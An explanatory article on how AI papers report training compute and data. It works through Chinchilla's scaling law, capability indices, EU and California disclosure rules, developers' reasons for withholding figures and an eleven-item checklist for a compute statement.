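# Reporting training compute and data in AI research papers: what disclosure reveals and what it cannot show about capability

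## Training compute, training data and capability: the terms and units

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs to train an AI model, and training data is the material from which the model learns. Capability is what the finished model can do, which researchers measure by its success on tasks. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a survey of more than 120 notable systems by the research group Epoch AI, found that training compute had risen ten-billion-fold since 2010. How closely capability follows compute and data is harder to determine.

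Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022, can illustrate most of these terms. It is old and weak by present standards, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports its size, data, compute and test results together. DeepMind also built it for a direct comparison with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same amount of compute differently.

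### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

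A token count of this sort covers all the text the model processed in training, including repeats. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens is not the size of its text collection, because training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through only about an eighth of the computer code.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text. The training program compares the prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this until the planned tokens run out. Post-training is all the training after that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. The Chinchilla figures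 above cover pretraining, but with a recent model one always has to check which stages a figure covers.

### FLOP as a count, and how big the numbers are

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Papers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" loosely for either, and often only the context shows whether a figure is a total or a speed.

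Training Chinchilla took about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. A more exact count in an appendix to the Chinchilla paper gives 6.3 × 10^23 for the same budget, 9% more, so the second digit of such a figure means little. By convention, the count covers only the final training run. One practical reason, according to Epoch AI, is that researchers rarely publish how much compute their experiments and discarded runs used.

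Eight billion people each doing one sum a second nonstop would take about 400,000 years to do 10^23 sums. A more useful yardstick is an imaginary cluster of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second. The right-hand column below gives the model Hoffmann and colleagues would have recommended for each budget, with the first and last rows interpolated from their estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips | Recommended model |
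|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 28 hours | 28 billion parameters, 0.6 trillion tokens |
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 6.7 days | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| 10^25 | 116 days | 280 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens |
| 10^26 | 3.2 years | 0.9 trillion parameters, 19 trillion tokens |

With 100,000 such chips, 10^26 FLOP would take under twelve days.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

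Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so lower is better. To compute it, researchers run the model over text held out of training, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, and average the results.

Suppose a model predicts the rest of the sentence "The kettle is on the stove" from "The kettle", giving probability 0.2 to "is", then 0.1 to "on", 0.8 to "the" and 0.5 to "stove". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, the loss, is 1.21. A correct token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one given probability 0.001 adds 6.9. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here it is 3.3, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 3.3 equally likely tokens.

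Perplexity also measures compression, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a program needs to store it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore treats predictors and compressors as equivalent, and proposes perplexity as a common metric for comparing models from different developers.

A loss figure means little unless the text it was measured on is named. On WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75. On a different collection, Hoffmann and colleagues measured bits per byte of text so that the way a model splits words into tokens would not matter. Chinchilla scored 0.667 bits per byte on web pages and only 0.337 on code, which is more predictable. The researchers also warned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so more of the test material may have leaked into its training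 data.

Measuring a trend in loss therefore requires a fixed test set. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. These losses can be compared with one another, but not with Chinchilla's loss on Wikipedia.

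### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts pretraining loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. To get theirs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because the next word is not always predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow.

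With the constants as printed, the formula for predicted loss is L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94, for Chinchilla (N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion) and 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99, for Gopher. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's fourfold size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03, but its smaller training set raises it by 0.09. Doubling any model's parameters reduces the middle term by 21%, and doubling its tokens reduces the last term by 18%.

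The constants did not survive scrutiny, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the curve. The original fitting program, it turned out, had stopped before reaching the best fit, which the original team confirmed. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 did further damage. Here is Chinchilla's predicted loss under each set of constants:

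| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The total hardly changes, but the share that comes from limited data falls by more than half, and the advice on how to spend a budget depends on that share. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which is odd because Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a smaller one on far more data.

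The constants are also specific to one dataset and one way of training. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to C4, a collection of web text, and found that the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget was 70 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion under the original constants. Most of this difference probably comes from the faulty original fit, because the corrected constants give about 72 billion on the original dataset too. The gap between code and web pages above is better evidence that the constants depend on the data, because text that is easier to predict must have a lower E.

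The advice to increase parameters and data in step has held up well, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways. The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of a much larger model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates in compute. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared ways of collecting the small runs and of extending the curve to 20 times their compute, and found that no combination was always best.

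### Measuring capability

Researchers fit these curves to loss partly because loss falls smoothly, while task scores change much less regularly. But people want models to perform tasks, so capability is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing gives a score of 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, compared with 89.8% for human experts.

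A benchmark like this is useful for only a short time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, MMLU scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately reach is about 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. MMLU can no longer distinguish between the best models, and Chinchilla would have scored near zero on a benchmark hard enough to do so.

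The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the prediction is 50%. If the product in the brackets is 1, it is 73%; at 2 it is 88%, and at 3 it is 95%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to the real scores, which in the original paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. If models that do well on one test do badly on another, the second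 comes out as harder, and a model that never took the first still gets a place on the same scale. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four results before it rates a model.

Epoch AI chose the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no true zero, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A ten-point gap also does not equal ten percentage points on any test, as three models from Epoch AI's data show. The mock AIME is a practice version of an American school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems.

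| Model | ECI | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| Grok-3 mini | 140 | 78% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning setting) | 150 | 87% | 25% |

Over the first ten points, scores rise sharply on the school competition but barely change on FrontierMath. Over the next ten, the pattern roughly reverses.

According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That holds only within the statistical model, because the equal steps come from the choice of the S-shaped curve and the assumption that every benchmark follows it. The gain is easier to interpret as time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so ten points is between eight and nine months of progress at the frontier. The gain can also be related to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can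 complete at a set success rate. When the index began, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length, so ten points would correspond to roughly a factor of four.

Small gaps between index values are less reliable than large ones. Epoch AI has put Chinchilla at 111, with an uncertainty range of 90 to 116, and Gopher at 104, with a range of 82 to 110. Chinchilla is surely the better model, since it did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but the seven-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much better. Ho and colleagues also concede that one number can't fully describe capability. For example, Claude models did better than their index values predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

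For Chinchilla, the inputs are the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind chose. The loss is an intermediate measure that describes the trained model only as a predictor of text. The 67.6% on MMLU is an output. The scaling law relates the inputs to the loss, but not to the MMLU score. Post-training can then raise task scores a great deal, but the pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on that stage.

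## Why researchers, forecasters and regulators ask for these figures

The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher is possible because DeepMind published both models' parameter and token counts, which anyone can convert into FLOP. Other researchers have often disclosed less. In *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu reviewed the papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021. None of the papers stated its training compute unambiguously, for example as a number of FLOP.

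Advocates of reporting training compute give three reasons for it. Compute figures would help other researchers reproduce and compare results. Forecasters could use them to chart how performance rises with compute and extrapolate to models nobody has trained yet. The figures would also give regulators a definite number to act on, because a developer can count FLOP before anyone knows what a model can do.

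They wanted the total FLOP of the final training run, along with the number format, since a chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. They did not consider the hardware and training time an adequate substitute. They thought it more rigorous to include experiments and tuning as well, but did not insist. Counting only the final run by default suits some purposes better than others.

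### More compute or better methods

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, published by the data website Our World in Data, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) build on the forecasting reason to argue that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of their models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want the public to know where the technology stands, and the article proposes training compute as the easiest place to start.

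The article attributes AI progress partly to companies using more compute and partly to researchers finding better ways to design and train models, which it calls know-how. The supply of compute is limited because very few factories make the most advanced chips, new power plants and grid connections take years, and governments restrict who may buy the chips. If progress has come mostly from compute, it could slow down when chips or electricity run short. Know-how has no such bottlenecks, so progress that comes mostly from it could stay fast and leave governments little time to react.

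Forecasters need compute figures to tell how much AI progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the saving from better methods. If a model is trained with 10^25 FLOP and its method needs a third of the compute of a reference method, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effective compute of the best models grows 12-fold a year. That growth could come from 4.3 times as much compute and methods 2.8 times as efficient, or from 1.5 times as much compute and methods eight times as efficient. Anyone who sees only the finished models would see the same progress in both cases. But if compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year in the first case and eightfold in the second.

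| | Mostly compute | Mostly know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Two years' gain while both grow | about 144-fold | 144-fold |
| Two years' gain with compute frozen | about 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Time to gain 144-fold with compute frozen | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |

The last two rows rest on the disputed assumption that researchers keep finding efficiency gains at the old rate without any more compute. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use the same chips as training. Some ideas also help only in large models, so nobody can confirm them on small ones. However, laboratories would keep their existing chips under a freeze. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also notes that researchers invented the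 transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with about as much compute and data as earlier work had used. But the transformer dates from 2017, and one invention is weak evidence of the average pace.

The result is very sensitive to this assumption. If the freeze halved the pace in the right-hand column, efficiency would grow 8-fold every two years instead of every year, giving the same two-year gain as in the left-hand column. To judge how likely such a slowdown is, forecasters would need to know how much compute goes into experiments, which a final-run figure leaves out.

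To separate the effects of compute from those of know-how, they need the total training compute for each leading model, with the same stages counted every time. Pretraining compute used to be close to the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI law. Since then, developers have come to rely heavily on post-training and on text generated by other models, both of which can use a great deal of compute. Counting only pretraining would leave out that growth in compute and attribute its effects to know-how.

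Forecasters currently rely mostly on estimates. Epoch AI keeps a database of 1,102 notable models. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train such models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, but about half of them have no compute figure. The gaps are worst for leading models, where the figures matter most. Ritchie (2026) compiled a timeline of these models in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. None of them has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate.

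Existing estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The highest is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and an error of that size would put the true figure anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to nearly 3 × 10^28. With errors that large, nobody could tell 4.3-fold from 1.5-fold yearly growth without many years of data.

Publishing the FLOP figures would fix this part of the problem but not all of it. The estimate of know-how is total progress divided by the growth in compute, so any error in the 12-fold total carries over into that estimate, however exact the FLOP figures are.

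### Reproducing, comparing and paying for a training run

Researchers who want to repeat a result need to know how much compute it takes. The figure for the final training run is enough for retraining Chinchilla itself, but checking the scaling law also requires training the roughly 400 smaller models, whose compute that figure doesn't include. A paper should therefore report the compute for every run its claims depend on. It should also report the hardware, because a group with enough compute may still lack chips with enough memory.

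Researchers need the training compute of both a new model and the model it beats to tell whether the improvement came from a better method or from more compute. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, so extra compute cannot explain Chinchilla's higher MMLU score. If DeepMind had given Chinchilla ten times as much, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the new balance between parameters and tokens. Tuning can also distort a comparison. A team that tries 200 settings of its own method and only one of the old method has used more compute on its own, even if the two final runs match exactly. A fair comparison therefore needs the tuning compute for both methods. Researchers can also use these figures across many models to measure how fast methods improve, as one study cited by Sevilla and colleagues did for image classifiers.

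A FLOP figure also shows which groups could have done the work. A university laboratory with eight chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second, would need 145 days for a run of 10^23 FLOP and about 40 years for one of 10^25. A rough figure is enough for this purpose, because the longer run would be impractical for the laboratory whether it took 40 years or 50. Sevilla and colleagues also want papers to name the compute provider, to show who depends on whose machines.

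FLOP are least useful for energy accounting. Suppose each of those chips draws one kilowatt, cooling included. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 2,800 megawatt-hours, but a chip that did twice as many operations per joule would need half as much. The best figure is metered energy use in megawatt-hours. Without it, an estimate needs the FLOP, the type of chip, the utilisation (the share of its peak speed that the chip achieved) and the overhead of the data centre. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the European Commission says a full picture requires data on computation, electricity and hardware, and that it is looking at everyday use as well as training. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, says the lack of a common standard for counting compute has made the environmental impact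 of AI hard to measure.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Regulators use training compute mainly to decide which models deserve attention. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that it saw no practical way to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose. It chose compute instead because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission still calls compute an imperfect proxy.

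The EU uses two training compute thresholds to help decide which rules in its AI Act apply to a model. Under guidelines on the Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Chinchilla exceeds that compute threshold and generates language, so it would qualify. Article 51 of the Act sets the higher threshold, presuming that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, about 17 times Chinchilla's compute. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept this threshold. The developer of a model above it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

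Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the same notice that the model is an exception. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as carrying systemic risk, but the article does not require it to include their compute. A listed model may have used less than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds.

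A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to adjust its compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

Annex XI of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document the actual figures for training compute, training time, number of parameters, amount of data and energy use. Most developers of open models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. Under Article 53, developers must give this documentation to the authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. A summary of the training content is the only part of the training record that every developer must publish.

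The *Model Documentation Form* sets out how much each reader gets to see. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The AI Office, listed in the form's first column, is the Commission's enforcement body, and national authorities must get their figures through it.

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
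| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | None |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | None |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | None |
| Energy for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | None |

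On the form, developers also explain how they arrived at their compute figure, because the European Commission has not yet set a method. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

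California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report such models to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

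Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer has to publish a report with each new model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, covering, for example, its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The required contents do not include the compute figure, so a reader can infer from a model's report that it probably passed the threshold, but not by how much.

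So the EU can obtain the number that forecasters want, at more than enough precision, and forecasters still cannot see it.

### Why developers withhold the figures, and the replies

OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models. Sastry and colleagues see compute as a promising way to regulate AI, but they list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks.

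Developers have a serious competitive reason to withhold compute figures. If two models score alike and one took a fifth of the compute, a rival learns that a fivefold saving exists and is worth looking for. The public would learn the same thing, so no version of the figure can fully inform forecasters without also informing competitors. The best reply is that a total does not reveal how the developer made the saving. A rival would still have to find the method, and it can already guess that one exists by comparing prices, speeds and test scores.

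Security is a weaker reason for withholding total training compute, though it may justify withholding other details. A hostile government might learn from the total roughly what it would cost to match a model, but it would not get the parameters or training code that a thief would want. The location and layout of a computing cluster are more sensitive than the FLOP count, and neither forecasters nor other researchers need them.

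How much work reporting takes depends on the developer. Sevilla and colleagues found that software for measuring compute sometimes overcounts or undercounts, and they asked the makers of the main programming frameworks to build in a reliable counter. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says that small companies could use shared tools instead of inventing their own accounting. For an ordinary language model, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token already gives a usable estimate in about a minute. The largest developers can hardly object to the work, since they need the figure for regulators anyway, and Ritchie argues that they could publish it the same day.

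A more technical worry is that companies would count compute differently, making a table of published figures misleading. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, recommends counting all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Until every company follows the same rule, each figure needs a sentence explaining what it covers.

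Outsiders would also have to take the figure on trust. Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, but the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research service, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. For a single number in a paper, the more cautious view seems right, because a reader has no access to the machines. If the paper also gives parameter and token counts, the reader can at least check that the compute figure is consistent with them.

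As a compromise, a developer could give rivals less information by publishing a range or rounding the figure to one significant digit. Rounding this way changes a figure by at most a third, and the ratio between two figures by at most a factor of two. Two years of 4.3-fold annual growth multiply compute by about 18, which would appear as at least 9 after rounding. Two years of 1.5-fold annual growth multiply it by 2.25, which would appear as at most 4.5. One digit is enough to tell these two cases apart. An order of magnitude, which is all that national authorities in the EU receive, is not enough, because either rise could appear as tenfold. A range as wide as a factor of ten has the same problem.

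A developer could also publish the exact figure a year or so late, when rivals have less use for it. Forecasters studying trends over several years and researchers comparing methods would lose little, but the figure would come too late for anyone who wants a warning. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that companies should state before training what capabilities they expect, and provide further information to check the prediction against, so that governments can prepare and can later see whether the company did as it promised. Planned compute would be an obvious inclusion. The closest requirement in current law is the EU's two-week notice, which can fall due before training ends but goes only to the Commission.

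## What a full compute and data statement contains, and how often papers give one

A full compute and data statement has eleven items and usually fits in one paragraph. If a paper gives only a total, such as 6 × 10^22 FLOP, readers can't tell which stages it covers or how it was obtained. Authors should start keeping records before the first experiment, because details such as the length of an abandoned run are hard to remember a year later.

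### What to state, item by item

1. The total FLOP, with the counting method. One significant figure is enough for most readers, and two is about as much as the methods can support. A team can add up the operations in every layer of the model, or use the shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, warn that the shortcut leaves out operations that involve no parameters. These occur mainly in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The designs they tested needed between 7 and 17 FLOP per active parameter per token. Some training programs also discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so the authors should say whether the total includes this repeated work. Readers can then tell whether two papers' totals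 are comparable.

2. The type and number of chips. Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and "256 H100 GPUs" is far more useful than "a GPU cluster". Readers can look up the chip's peak speed and memory, and judge whether their own machines could do the job.

3. Chip-hours and calendar time. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so readers can work out what the run would cost them. Calendar time matters too, because 43,000 chip-hours can mean a week on 256 chips or a month on 60.

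4. The number format. An H100 has twice the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic that it has in 16-bit arithmetic, so a reader who guesses the wrong format will misjudge the FLOP by a factor of two.

5. Utilisation. Chip-hours multiplied by peak speed and utilisation should give the total in item 1. Authors usually calculate utilisation from that same total, so agreement mostly confirms their arithmetic. The better test is whether the value is plausible. Large runs tend to manage something like 30 to 50%, and a claim of 80% would suggest a mistake in one of the other figures.

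6. The stages covered. The authors should give pretraining and post-training separately, and say whether post-training includes the text that the model generated while practising. If they started from an existing model, they should name it, because their own run may have been cheap only thanks to someone else's pretraining. Readers need this item before they compare any two totals.

7. Failed and preliminary runs. These belong in a separate figure, in chip-hours if nobody counted the FLOP. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 conference on language processing, asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, which is a workable minimum. The cost of this work can exceed that of the final run. IBM told Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million. The final pretraining run took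 $2 million of that, the search for good settings another $2 million, post-training and its experiments $2 million, and data processing $4 million. Readers who have this item can budget for a similar project. If the authors split it by method, readers can also check whether the new method had more tuning than the old one.

8. Parameters, total and active. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so most of the parameters do nothing for any given token. The active parameters largely determine the FLOP, while the total determines how much memory a user needs. Wan, Han and colleagues compared three designs with nearly the same FLOP per token, and their totals ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion parameters.

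9. Tokens seen and unique tokens. The number of tokens seen goes into the FLOP calculation. Dividing it by the number of unique tokens gives the average number of passes through the data, so readers can tell 2 trillion fresh tokens from 0.2 trillion read ten times.

10. Sources, with their shares and the date when collection ended. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cite a good example, Meta's report on its language model Llama 1. It gave the shares of seven named sources, from 67% for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Readers can check whether the training data covered the languages and subjects that the authors tested, and whether a benchmark was already online when collection ended.

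11. Tests for train-test overlap, which can inflate scores. The authors should describe the search method, list the benchmarks they searched for and give the share of questions that matched. Scores with and without the matching questions let readers see how much of a result might be memory.

If the authors do not know a figure, or are not allowed to publish it, they should say so, because readers cannot tell why a figure is missing. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers releasing a new version of a model state which parts of the earlier documentation still apply and where to find them. Developers do not need to repeat those parts.

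### One invented run, described twice

Here is a full statement for an invented language model.

> The model has 32 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active for each token. Pretraining took 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which we counted layer by layer, including attention but excluding repeated calculations. It ran for seven days on 256 H100 GPUs (43,000 GPU-hours) in 16-bit arithmetic, at 35% utilisation. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took another 0.6 × 10^22 FLOP (10,000 GPU-hours), including the compute used to generate the model's practice text. Smaller experiments and one abandoned run, not counted above, took 60,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining used 2 trillion tokens, drawn from 0.8 trillion unique tokens: 70% web pages from Common Crawl up to March 2026, 20% public code and 10% scientific papers. We searched the data from every stage for any run of 13 words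 shared with a question in the four benchmarks we report. Between 1% and 6% of the questions matched, and the appendix gives scores with and without them.

The pretraining total is consistent with both the model and data sizes and the hardware use. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, 4 billion active parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and attention could easily account for the remaining 11% of the total. The hardware estimate is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, based on 43,000 GPU-hours at 35% of an H100's 16-bit peak of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

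Now the same run as a hurried author might describe it:

> We trained our 32-billion-parameter model on more than a trillion high-quality tokens, after removing contaminated documents. Training took a week on 256 H100 GPUs.

All of this is true, but the numbers seem inconsistent. The shortcut gives at least 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP for 32 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, but 256 H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic can perform only 1.5 × 10^23 in a week. A careful reader would suspect a mixture of experts or 8-bit arithmetic, but could not tell which. A reader who missed the discrepancy would accept 1.9 × 10^23, which is 3.6 times too high. Knowing the real token count would increase the error, because the shortcut would then give a figure seven times too high.

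The short version also leaves out 70,000 GPU-hours of experiments and post-training. A group that budgeted for the stated week would have less than two-fifths of the compute the original team used. Readers also can't tell that the model went through its data two and a half times on average. The remark about contaminated documents doesn't help them either, because it leaves out the benchmark, the search method and the remaining rate of overlap.

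### What NeurIPS and the Transparency Index ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, has authors fill in a checklist that includes a question on compute. Academic researchers also score AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and published its third edition in 2025. A foundation model is a large general model that other people build on. Each company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, and nine of the indicators concern compute.

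*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects the compute questions of eight conferences, including NeurIPS. The NeurIPS wording compares with the Index as follows.

| Subject | NeurIPS question on compute | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | For each run and in total, with no fixed unit | Usually FLOP, to one significant figure, for all stages and with the counting method |
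| Hardware | Type of processor, memory and storage | Type and number of chips |
| Provider | Own cluster or cloud company | Name of the provider |
| Failed and preliminary runs | Whether the project used more compute than the paper reports | How much compute the project used, experiments included |
| Energy, carbon and water | Not included | One indicator for each |
| Amount of training data | Not included | One significant figure for each type of data |
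| Train-test overlap | Not included | Figures and method for every capability test reported |

NeurIPS asks for a compute figure for each run in the paper, so a reader can see how much compute the baseline used as well as the new method. The Index covers only a company's main model. The Index is stricter on preliminary work, because a company has to give an amount, while a NeurIPS author can just answer "yes". Neither asks separately for number format, utilisation or unique tokens, so a company can earn the Index's point for data size by reporting "4 trillion tokens" without saying how many were repeats.

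NeurIPS authors assess their own papers, while two researchers independently score every answer for the Index. NeurIPS rejects submissions that lack the checklist, according to the instructions copied in *paper information checklist*, but authors may answer "no" or "n/a" to its questions. On the separate question about releasing code, guidance from NeurIPS (2022) gave "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer. In 2025, the two Index researchers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

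ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks for the amount of compute and the type of resource. ICLR and COLM have no compute question, though authors can volunteer the information in a reproducibility statement. The main language-processing conferences share a checklist through ACL Rolling Review, which tells reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation.

The computer vision conference CVPR introduced a separate compute form for 2026. Authors have to submit it, but only the hardware section is compulsory, and that takes about five minutes. In the optional sections, they can report the compute used for their main result, their strongest baseline, and the whole project, including failed attempts. They can use chip-hours, which the form's notes describe as easier to track, or FLOP, which do not depend on the hardware. Authors who prefer not to report anything can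 explain why instead. Lundqvist (2026) attached a copy of the form's notes to a workshop paper.

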